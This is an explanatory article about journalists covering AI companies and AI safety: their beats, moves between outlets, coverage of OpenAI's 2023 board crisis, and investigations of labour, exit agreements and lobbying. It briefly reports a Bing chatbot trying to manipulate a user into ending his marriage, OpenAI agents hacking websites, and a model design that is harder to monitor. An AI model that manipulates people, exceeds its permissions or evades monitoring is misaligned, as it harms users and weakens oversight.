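# Journalists who cover AI and AI safety at major news outlets

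## Who covers AI, and how they have moved between outlets

Journalists who cover artificial intelligence (AI) write about the companies that build it, the officials who try to regulate it and the people it affects. AI was a small part of technology reporting for years, but coverage grew after the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2026, some newsrooms had a reporter assigned to a single AI company. A fairly small group of journalists supplies most of what outsiders know about the inside of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. The same journalists have covered AI safety, the effort to keep such systems from doing serious harm, for a general audience. The most severe danger in that field is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent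 catastrophe.

The labs publish many research papers and product announcements, but they choose what goes in them. OpenAI and Anthropic also grew as private companies, with no duty to publish their accounts. So people usually learn about a lab's losses, or a quarrel among its executives, from a reporter with a source inside.

### What the job involves

In September 2026 The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business, was seeking a reporter whose beat would be OpenAI. Roush (2026) reprinted the job notice in *The Information seeks an OpenAI reporter* on Talking Biz News, a trade site that tracks business journalists. The reporter would cover OpenAI's leaders, finances, research, products and policy fights. A background in technology was optional, but applicants needed a record of breaking news and "high-level sources who trust you with hard information".

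Such a reporter is after scoops, facts that one outlet publishes before any other. To attract applicants, the editors listed some of The Information's own in the notice: OpenAI's plans for a web search product, its drift away from Microsoft's data centres, its internal forecasts of revenue and cash burn, and executives' irritation with how chief executive Sam Altman managed them. One scoop that bears directly on safety concerned worries inside OpenAI about the "loop transformer", a new model design that makes an AI system harder to monitor. The notice is a recruiting pitch, and the claims to have been first are The Information's own, but it is still a fair guide to what the trade rewards.

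Companies volunteer little of that material, so reporters usually rely on internal documents and anonymous sources. Reporters know who these sources are but withhold their names, because employees who talk may be breaking confidentiality agreements and risking their jobs. Readers therefore cannot judge the sources themselves and can only judge the reporter by whether earlier stories proved accurate, which is a good reason to know who the reporters are.

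### The kinds of journalist on the beat

Some reporters cover particular AI companies. At the New York Times, Cory Weinberg covers Anthropic from San Francisco and Grace Kay covers Elon Musk's AI efforts from New York, according to the editors' memo in Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times hires two new reporters on Tech team*. Their colleague Mike Isaac covers Silicon Valley and the AI companies, Erin Griffith covers start-ups and venture capital, and Eli Tan covers Meta, according to the show notes of *Hard Fork*, the paper's technology podcast. Beatrice Nolan covers Anthropic and Google DeepMind for Fortune from London, according to her staff page, *Beatrice Nolan*. Stephen Council took on OpenAI and Anthropic at Business Insider, which was expanding its San Francisco staff, according to *Business Insider hires two reporters to cover AI, emerging tech* (Roush, 2026).

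Other reporters cover the computing and money that AI labs depend on. The Wall Street Journal hired Anissa Gardizy to cover cloud computing and AI infrastructure, the rented computers and data centres on which models run, as Talking Biz News announced. Miles Kruppa used to write about the lenders, private equity firms and sovereign wealth funds that pay for this infrastructure, and *The Economist hires Kruppa as tech correspondent* (Roush, 2026) reports his latest move. Benoît Morenne writes from London about the global race to build, finance and regulate AI. *Morenne named international tech reporter at WSJ* (Roush, 2026) announced his post on 4 December. At the Financial Times, Madhumita Murgia, formerly the paper's AI editor, now oversees its technology and AI news worldwide, as Roush (2026) reported in November in *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor*.

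Policy reporters work mostly in capitals, and their sources are legislators, agency staff and lobbyists. Naomi Nix covers policy, regulation and the technology industry's political influence for TIME from Washington, a beat the magazine's editors assigned her in a staff memo published on 31 August (TIME, 2026). She previously spent four years covering Meta and social media for the Washington Post, and before that she covered technology lobbying for Bloomberg News.

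Magazine writers get more time and words, and they often depend on interviews, briefings or visits that a company can grant or withdraw. Harry Booth of TIME co-wrote a March 2026 cover story about Anthropic's rise and its standoff with the Trump administration after reporting inside the company. The magazine's August cover story on OpenAI also drew on what the editors called "unprecedented access". Investigative writers can sometimes work without such access. Manisha Ganguly, whom TIME hired from the Guardian, made her name exposing war crimes through open-source intelligence, which uses public material such as photographs and satellite images. Her beat at TIME is AI and national security.

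Columnists and podcast hosts interpret the news and may give their opinions of it. Kevin Roose, a Times columnist from 2017 until this year, is the best known. His website now describes him as a contributing writer at The Atlantic, a podcast host and the author of *The AGI Chronicles*, a 2026 book about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). He based the book on more than 150 interviews with insiders at the three labs. The Times has since hired Jasmine Sun for its Opinion section, which is separate from its newsroom. According to the memo in Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion*, she will write a weekly AI newsletter and contribute to the paper's editorials on technology.

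Some journalists who cover AI own the outlet they write for. Casey Newton was the longtime Silicon Valley editor of The Verge before he founded his newsletter, Platformer, in October 2020, according to his biography there. Sharon Goldman left Fortune in 2026 to start Ground Level AI, a newsletter and podcast that she planned to publish two or three times a week.

The jobs below are some of the main ones covering AI, as employers, trade publications and the journalists themselves described them in 2026. Bloomberg, Reuters, Politico, Wired, MIT Technology Review and The New Yorker also cover AI.

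| Outlet | Journalists and what they cover | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Cory Weinberg: Anthropic. Grace Kay: Musk's AI efforts. Mike Isaac: Silicon Valley and AI companies. Erin Griffith: start-ups and venture capital. Eli Tan: Meta. Jasmine Sun: AI, for Opinion | Editor and Publisher; Editor and Publisher; The New York Times |
| The Information | Stephanie Palazzolo: AI | Roush |
| Wall Street Journal | Anissa Gardizy: cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Benoît Morenne: the global AI race | Talking Biz News; Roush |
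| Financial Times | Madhumita Murgia: editor for technology and AI news | Roush |
| The Economist | Miles Kruppa: technology, from San Francisco | Roush |
| TIME | Billy Perrigo (London) and Andrew Chow (Washington): AI. Naomi Nix: policy and lobbying. Manisha Ganguly: AI and national security. Harry Booth: frontier labs and start-ups. Dayana Sarkisova: senior editor | TIME |
| Fortune | Beatrice Nolan: Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Jeremy Kahn: AI editor | Fortune |
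| Business Insider | Stephen Council: OpenAI and Anthropic. Rya Jetha: robotics | Roush |
| Washington Post | Miriam Waldvogel: technology and AI | Talking Biz News |
| Christian Science Monitor | Aaron Glantz: AI bureau chief | Talking Biz News |
| The Atlantic | Kevin Roose: contributing writer | Roose |
| Platformer | Casey Newton: founder and editor | Platformer |
| Ground Level AI | Sharon Goldman: AI | Talking Biz News |

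None of these job descriptions is devoted entirely to AI safety. Readers mostly learn about the subject from reporters assigned to cover a company. The reading list for one October episode of *Hard Fork* included a story headlined "OpenAI Ignored Employees' Warnings About Safely Testing A.I. Models", and Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, wrote in September about OpenAI's software agents hacking websites. This arrangement suits stories about what a lab knew and when. It is probably less suited to slower questions, such as whether a safety method works, because the answers to those don't come from employee leaks.

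### Four departures from The Information

In 2026 The Information lost four reporters to larger and older publications. Gardizy left for the Journal after three years and was due to start there on 6 July. Kruppa was due to start at The Economist on 5 October. The Times announced on 22 October that it had hired Weinberg and Kay.

Weinberg's move best shows how a reporter can take a beat to a new outlet. He joined The Information from the San Francisco Business Times and stayed a decade, covering Airbnb, the rise and fall of WeWork and later Wall Street. Earlier in 2026, as Talking Biz News noted, he switched to covering Anthropic, and he broke what his new editors called "a string of stories" about the company. The Times then hired him to cover Anthropic. It got a reporter already established on the beat and presumably many of his sources, since people who leak tend to trust a reporter more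 than a publication, and The Information has to rebuild that trust with someone new.

Specialist sites arguably train reporters whom the big papers later hire, though some reporters already have experience when they join. Kruppa had covered venture capital for the Financial Times and Google for the Journal before he went to The Information. Kay arrived after five years of covering Musk's businesses for Business Insider. A specialist outlet seems to give such reporters a narrow subject and the time to become known in it, which makes general newspapers willing to hire them.

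Reporters also come from other small or specialised newsrooms. Council joined Business Insider from SFGATE, and Rya Jetha joined it from The San Francisco Standard, both local outlets. The Journal hired a TechCrunch reporter who had covered transport for a decade (Roush, 2026, *WSJ hires O'Kane to cover Tesla*). Some reporters took other routes. Morenne was already an energy reporter at the Journal, and Miriam Waldvogel of the Washington Post graduated in mathematics from Princeton only this year. Isabelle Bousquette, who wrote about how businesses use AI, is leaving the Journal after five years (Roush, 2026, *WSJ reporter Bousquette departing after five years*).

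Demand is high. In September the Journal was also looking for a San Francisco editor to run its coverage of AI, venture capital and "the high-stakes race for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human), according to the job notice posted in *WSJ seeks an AI and VC editor* (Roush, 2026).

TIME has expanded differently, adding posts in several cities at once. Nix started in Washington on 17 August and Ganguly was to start in London on 1 November. Booth, who joined the magazine in 2024, moves to San Francisco in January to cover the labs in person. The editors also plan to make the AI newsletter, *In the Loop*, a daily and to hold an AI leadership forum in Washington next year, after AI events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco. They want to bring the most influential AI leaders to such events, and they promise "access and accountability". Those goals can conflict, because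 these leaders are among the people TIME's reporters have to scrutinise.

### The end and relaunch of *Hard Fork*

The most visible departure of the year broke up *Hard Fork*, the Times podcast that Roose and Newton hosted together. It had become an AI show more or less by accident. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) recalls that they pitched it in 2021 expecting to cover cryptocurrency. It launched in the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four months after the launch, Roose published his long conversation with an early, unstable version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to persuade him to end his marriage. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became regular guests, and the hosts asked them how they meant to build their systems safely.

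In January 2026, the Times hired Vjeran Pavic to edit *Hard Fork* as a "video-first" programme (Roush, 2026, *NY Times hires editor for tech news show “Hard Fork”*). News came on 18 June that Roose would give up his column in August and start a company with Newton (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). A week later, the pair signed with UTA, a talent agency (Roush, 2026, *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency*). Their last episode of *Hard Fork* came out on 18 September.

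Part of the reason, Newton writes, is that years among company founders made him and Roose want to build something too. They also wanted to publish twice a week and get good at YouTube, where he thinks journalists have found it very hard to succeed.

Newton and Roose's new show, *Machine Gods*, is already running. *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026) announced its launch on 22 October, with episodes on Wednesdays and Fridays. The second episode featured two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Public radio stations will get the show in early 2027, according to NPR (2026), the American public broadcaster partnering with Newton and Roose. The Atlantic has also taken Roose on as a contributing writer and run an excerpt from his book. *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026) includes the editors' memo.

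Roose and Newton each own half of Machine Gods Media, the company behind their podcast, while NPR handles distribution and sells the advertising, according to Flynn and Fischer (2026) in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*. Platformer remains a separate business under Newton. The company also plans to make money from live events and merchandise, and its start-up funders include the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that trains and pays for AI reporters, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). Flynn and Fischer see the deal as part of a wider pattern in which journalists and other creators own their work and rely on an established organisation for things like a sales team. NPR's chief content officer, Nadine Zylstra, told them she is open to more arrangements that leave the rights with the creators. Newton told them he wanted radio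 because it reaches policymakers in Washington while AI law is under debate.

Roose and Newton are only relatively independent, since they still need a broadcaster's reach. They also brought an audience they had built while the Times paid for production. Going independent is a harder financial decision for a reporter without that head start, such as Goldman, who had written a Fortune cover story when she left but didn't have a hit podcast.

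The Times kept the name *Hard Fork*. On 1 October it told listeners that Max Read, who writes the newsletter Read Max, would be guest host "for the next few months" alongside Times reporters and outside experts. When he took over, the format changed from a conversation between two friends to a panel. In his first full episode, Isaac, Griffith and Tan discussed rogue AI agents and new personal assistants. In the next, the paper's religion correspondent talked about Anthropic's private meetings with religious scholars. By mid-November the Opinion editor, Kathleen Kingsbury, had called the podcast "relaunched" and named Sun as an occasional guest.

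Sun went against the trend of journalists moving to outlets they own. She was a product manager at Substack, whose software many independent writers use, and had built a following with a newsletter there. She also helped research and edit Roose's book. She then took a staff job at the paper Roose and Newton had left, in the same autumn that they launched their own company.

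## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis: who reported what, and what held up

OpenAI itself announced on Friday 17 November 2023 that its board had fired Sam Altman, before any reporter broke the news. In *Artificial* (2024), The Wall Street Journal's podcast series about the company, the paper's technology reporters recall hearing the news. One was on the way to buy a sandwich, another was in the woods with a Girl Scout troop, and a third got a text message from a parent and didn't believe it.

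The crisis lasted five days and ended with Altman back in charge. Reporters followed the negotiations well but explained rather badly why the directors had fired him, largely because Altman's allies were eager to talk and the directors were not.

### Five days of scoops

The only reason the directors gave in their announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and they removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Brockman quit the same day and gave the first inside account on X. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told Altman on a video call at noon that he was fired.

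Kara Swisher, a podcast host who has covered Silicon Valley since the 1990s, posted an explanation that day, citing sources who described a clash between the profit-seeking side of OpenAI, under Altman, and a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. At 7:13 p.m. The Information ran a briefing headlined "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI 'Safety' Before Ousting Altman" and suggested that the split could explain his abrupt exit. It also reported that senior researchers were resigning. The disagreement was real, but neither Swisher nor The Information had shown that it caused the firing.

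On Saturday, Axios obtained a memo to staff from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. He wrote that the firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and he blamed a "breakdown in communication". Oreskovic (2023) collected this and many of the weekend's other reports for Fortune in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. Axios reported the memo accurately, but the memo is evidence only of what an executive told employees, and Lightcap wasn't on the board. Directors later gave reasons that included doubts about whether Altman had been honest about safety reviews.

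The other Saturday stories were about the fight to bring Altman back:

- The New York Times, citing three anonymous sources, reported that Altman and Brockman were pitching a new AI company to investors.
- Forbes had multiple anonymous sources for a plan by OpenAI's investors to enlist Microsoft, its main backer. They would threaten lawsuits and the loss of computing power.
- The Verge reported that the directors had agreed "in principle" to resign and reinstate Altman, then "waffled" past a 5pm deadline.
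- The Information had another internal memo, in which the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff the company was "optimistic" about Altman's return.

The Verge's report was premature. In October 2025, in a sworn deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that the board agreed to resign and restore Altman only "later in the week". The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is the best check on many of these stories, although it covers only parts of his testimony.

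On Sunday, Bloomberg reported that Murati and other executives were pressing the board to take Altman back. It also reported that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would join a new board, which he later did. But the talks on Altman's return failed that night, and The Information reported that the directors had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the next interim chief executive.

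Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published a longer explanation in The Atlantic the same day, based on conversations with ten current and former employees. They described how the success of ChatGPT had widened a divide between staff who wanted to sell products quickly and staff who feared what they were building. The article was a good guide to OpenAI's culture, but employees mostly didn't know why four directors had voted as they did. Hao later wrote a book about the company, *Empire of AI*.

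Late on Sunday night in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join his company. Before seven on Monday morning, The Information reported that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and that Sutskever had signed their letter. More than 700 employees eventually made the threat. Shear said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over a specific safety disagreement, which should have made reporters warier of citing safety as the reason for the firing.

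The Information also reported that the directors had approached Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever later confirmed that the two companies discussed one, but how the talks began is still disputed. He recalled that his fellow director Helen Toner was the most supportive of the idea. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied that she hadn't set up the call and that he was wrong about the other directors' support.

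The Times published a more specific explanation on Tuesday 21 November. It reported that Altman had quarrelled with Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, over a paper she co-wrote that he thought criticised OpenAI and flattered Anthropic. This account has held up well. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it. He also confirmed the substance of a remark that Altman's supporters used against her, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Altman won his job back late on the night of 21 November.

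### The Q* letter

The most alarming story appeared on Wednesday 22 November, when the crisis was nearly over. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), by Anna Tong, Jeffrey Dastin and Krystal Hu of Reuters, reported that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Two anonymous sources linked the letter to an algorithm called Q* (pronounced "Q-Star") and described the letter as one item on a longer list of grievances against Altman.

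Q* itself sounded modest. Given vast computing power, it could solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students. Researchers were excited because language models of the time were unreliable at math, where a question usually has one right answer, and they hoped such reasoning would extend to science.

The Reuters reporters disclosed that they hadn't seen the letter, that its authors hadn't replied to them, and that they couldn't verify what Q* could do. Their sources didn't specify the dangers the letter described. One source said OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson responded that Murati had only alerted employees to media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

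Reuters also changed its wording. An earlier version said researchers "sent" the board a letter, but the later one said they "wrote" it, which leaves open whether the board received it. The web address of one syndicated copy still contains the claim that the letter "precipitated" the ouster, while its headline, from Reuters, makes the much weaker claim that the warning came "ahead of" the firing. Many readers had presumably seen the stronger claim by then.

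The Information reported on Q* too, but its story covered the breakthrough and not the letter, as The Decoder noted. In a follow-up, *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo called her outlet's original story "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters'. She explained that Q* could solve math problems it hadn't seen before, a real advance. She also quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who mocked the alarm by pointing to an OpenAI-powered Bing answer that said Australia doesn't exist.

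Alex Heath of The Verge contradicted Reuters. His source said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no role in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’*, a blog post written that week, notes that Reuters had two sources and Heath had one. It also criticises Fast Company for suggesting the breakthrough theory on Monday based only on speculation on X.

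The number of sources matters less here than whether they could know what the board had received. Reuters described its sources only as "familiar with the matter". A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who denied that the board had received the letter and said it wasn't clear anyone had written one. Directors may have wanted to avoid looking panicked, but these two people were better placed than Reuters's sources to know whether the board had received the letter.

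The project was real. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems step by step. The letter remains unconfirmed, and it is unlikely to have caused the firing, since Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

### Why the board acted

The New Yorker quoted a person close to the directors who said that Altman played them off against each other by lying about what others thought. A person familiar with Altman's view conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied that he had manipulated the board. In December 2023, people close to the directors began to give reporters examples of this behavior. Two people told TIME that Altman had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner out immediately. They said the episode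 was representative of his conduct and had not by itself prompted the firing.

Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post that senior OpenAI leaders had complained to the board that autumn, alleging that Altman had been "psychologically abusive" and had set employees against each other. Paris Marx recounts the story in Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart* (2024). The Post concluded that the directors had acted at least partly because they doubted they could oversee him. This substantially corrected the first weekend's coverage. In 2024, Mike Isaac and colleagues at the Times named one of the complainants, reporting that Murati had brought questions about Altman's management to the board. Gwern, a pseudonymous researcher, lists their article in an index of OpenAI coverage.

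Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal wrote the fullest account in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, which the Journal excerpted on 28 March that year. She drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. According to Hagey, Murati and Sutskever had been documenting Altman's behaviour, and the directors then kept quiet about their reasons partly to protect Murati, but didn't explain them even to her. Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

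The excerpt opens with the investor Peter Thiel warning Altman over dinner about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and that funds much AI safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, thought this was a bad way to open. He has strong opinions about Altman, but he praises Hagey's research and objects only to the framing. Her own evidence pointed away from a plot by safety advocates, but a reader who stopped early would think there was one.

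In his deposition, Sutskever described where much of this evidence came from. He had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and sent it by disappearing email because he feared leaks. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

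Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. The Post separately reported that Altman lost that job for putting his own interests first, while Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham denies that it fired him. Sutskever said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, but he did not say he had learned facts that changed his view of Altman.

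A reporter who confirms a story with a director and then with someone who has read the memo may think they have two independent sources when both are repeating Murati. Agreement between the later accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 helped clarify the crisis because the people involved had to speak for themselves. Murati testified that Altman had told different people opposite things, created "chaos" and at times been deceptive with her, but she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner described "a pattern of behavior, so no one single cause", involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, while Altman rejected the portrayal and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson"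 (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

Sutskever repeated his accusation in court, Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence. Safety was therefore a factor, but as a reason to want an honest chief executive rather than simply a reason to slow research down. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by then, which gave him little financial reason to attack the company's leader.

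The table sets some of the main claims in Hagey's account against other evidence.

| Hagey's claim | Other evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told directors that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Toner said in 2024 that he had lied about safety processes, according to Disconnect | Partly confirmed, by one director |
| Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, to the directors' surprise | OpenAI ended his ownership in 2024, according to an article that Gwern lists. Altman said he did not benefit | Ownership confirmed |
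| Altman didn't tell the board about ChatGPT before its release | Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified to the board's "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times | Confirmed in substance |
| Altman falsely told Sutskever that the director Tasha McCauley wanted Toner to leave | TIME's sources told a matching story without the names. Altman's side denied manipulation | Disputed |
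| Altman falsely told Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the safety board's review | Sutskever relied on Murati and never asked Kwon, the lawyer concerned, according to his deposition | Open |
| Sutskever had waited for a board on which Altman could be replaced | Sutskever agreed | Confirmed |
| Sutskever expected employees to cheer | He said he had expected no strong feelings either way | Corrected |

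Sutskever also testified that he had never spoken to Hagey for the article. She apparently reconstructed his thoughts from other people's accounts, accurately in one case and less accurately in the other.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz added older material in The New Yorker. They described memos by several OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported their findings. Amodei's notes suggest that the complaints didn't all begin with Murati, though he now runs OpenAI's closest rival.

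The trial did not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman, because Musk had sued over OpenAI's turn from charity to profit. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in May, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

### The charge against Kara Swisher

Marx, a technology critic, accuses Swisher of acting as "a central conduit" for Altman's version of events. By Marx's account, she presented the firing as an unjustified coup by internal rivals. She dismissed the claim that Altman was manipulative, saying this was typical of Silicon Valley chief executives. On CNN she called the board "incompetent" and argued it should resign so he could return.

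Marx also points to Swisher's relationship with Altman. She wrote in her memoir, *Burn Book*, that she had known and liked him since 2005, and he appeared with her at an event to promote it. In the book, she again explains the crisis as a conflict between optimists and "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster. In a passage Marx quotes, she defends her general approach by saying she is willing to give "flawed people" a little break.

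In *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, Bode makes the broader accusation that most journalists who depend on access to technology companies treated the directors as cranks. He quotes Marcus, who says Swisher blocked him on X for defending the board.

The charge is partly fair. OpenAI did have the factions Swisher described, and she was not alone in looking there for the cause, since The Information and The Atlantic also emphasised the divide over safety. Liking a source doesn't make a report false, and she disclosed that she liked this one. But she differed from other reporters in campaigning for an outcome while the directors' evidence was still secret. Her sources could tell her how badly Altman's allies wanted him back, but most had probably never seen the 52 pages that Sutskever sent to the board.

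## Investigations of AI companies and lobbyists, and who pays for them

Accounts of the board crisis conflicted, and most came from people who wouldn't give their names. Documents are stronger evidence, because a company can dispute what a payslip or a contract means but can't easily deny that it exists. Three of the four investigations below rely heavily on documents. The fourth traces where funding came from, and OpenAI has since asked the same about journalists' pay.

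### Kenyan data labellers

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published two months after ChatGPT came out, described the people who had helped make it less offensive. OpenAI needed examples labelled by people to train a filter that could detect violent, hateful and sexually abusive text. From November 2021, it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm, whose staff in Kenya read and labelled them. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

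TIME's Billy Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips. He also interviewed four of the workers, who stayed anonymous to protect their livelihoods. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the team, could earn at most $1.44 an hour, less than the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally.

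Sama disputed the details. It put pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour but wouldn't say which jobs earned the higher figures, and it said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Three workers said managers expected 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. OpenAI confirmed that the work had gone into ChatGPT and said Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. None of this weakens the main finding much, because Sama's own lowest figure is under $2.

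The most serious allegation came from a billing document. In February 2022 Sama delivered 1,400 images for a separate OpenAI project, and the document listed some of them under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI replied that it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. It said it hadn't opened them and so couldn't confirm what they showed.

The article did not end the work, because Sama had cancelled it almost a year earlier. Sama said it did so because OpenAI had asked for illegal images. The four workers said their managers told them the reason was Perrigo's February 2022 investigation of Sama's content moderation for Facebook. Three days after that story, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Both explanations may be true. The Facebook story led to a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to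 unionise, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

After the cancellation, most of the roughly three dozen labellers moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families". In January 2023 Sama gave up its Facebook contract too, eliminating some 200 jobs in Nairobi. Perrigo reported all of this, which makes the article more useful than a simple exposé.

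### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Ilya Sutskever and other senior staff left OpenAI in May 2024, almost nobody who had worked there would say why. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported a reason for the silence. She had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees, which barred them for life from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

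The agreement mattered to every reporter covering AI because it gave the people best placed to describe OpenAI's safety practices a very large financial reason to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, was one of the few who spoke openly. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders.

Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't. This only partly addressed the problem, since the threat could work without being carried out. He also apologised and said he "did not know this was happening and I should have", as Gizmodo reported. Days later Piper published a second story, based on a larger leak. The leak's main finding, reflected in the title of Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, was that OpenAI had pressed people hard to sign. Altman and other senior executives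 had also signed documents containing the equity terms.

A chief executive's signature makes ignorance a poor excuse, even though it doesn't prove that the executive read the page. Readers could also weigh this evidence without trusting an unnamed insider. OpenAI dropped the equity threat and told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticism. Of the four investigations, this one produced the quickest and clearest change in a company's conduct.

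### Politico on lobbying in Washington

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, began a series on how donors worried about AI were gaining influence in Washington. His main subject was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the story in Fortune. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a young nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year government placements, according to an interview with its director in The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023).

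Critics quoted by Politico feared that the arrangement would tilt AI law towards the donors' priorities. One, the AI researcher Deborah Raji, argued that a licensing system for AI would entrench a few wealthy firms, including those in Open Philanthropy's own network. The New American, a conservative magazine, repeated her argument along with Open Philanthropy's reply. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, said Horizon was a separate organisation. Its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, before they could set up a legal entity of their own. He denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

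Horizon has said that its programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports this defence alongside an objection from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thinks fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

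Levine and Horizon responded to a charge of direct control, which doesn't resolve Stretton's objection. A foundation can decide that Congress needs more staff from one kind of background without choosing the fellows itself. But Congress has accepted fellows on outside salaries for decades. Politico also established who funds the Horizon fellows more firmly than it established that they influenced legislation, which is much harder to prove.

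The story most visibly affected the funder's public relations. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that critical coverage, especially Politico's, bothered Open Philanthropy. In 2025, Open Philanthropy hired more political communications staff and changed its name.

On 16 October 2026, three years after the Horizon story, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico also had three sources who knew of the effort, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Publishing the full text mattered more than the sources did, because lawyers could examine it over the weekend and argue about particular clauses.

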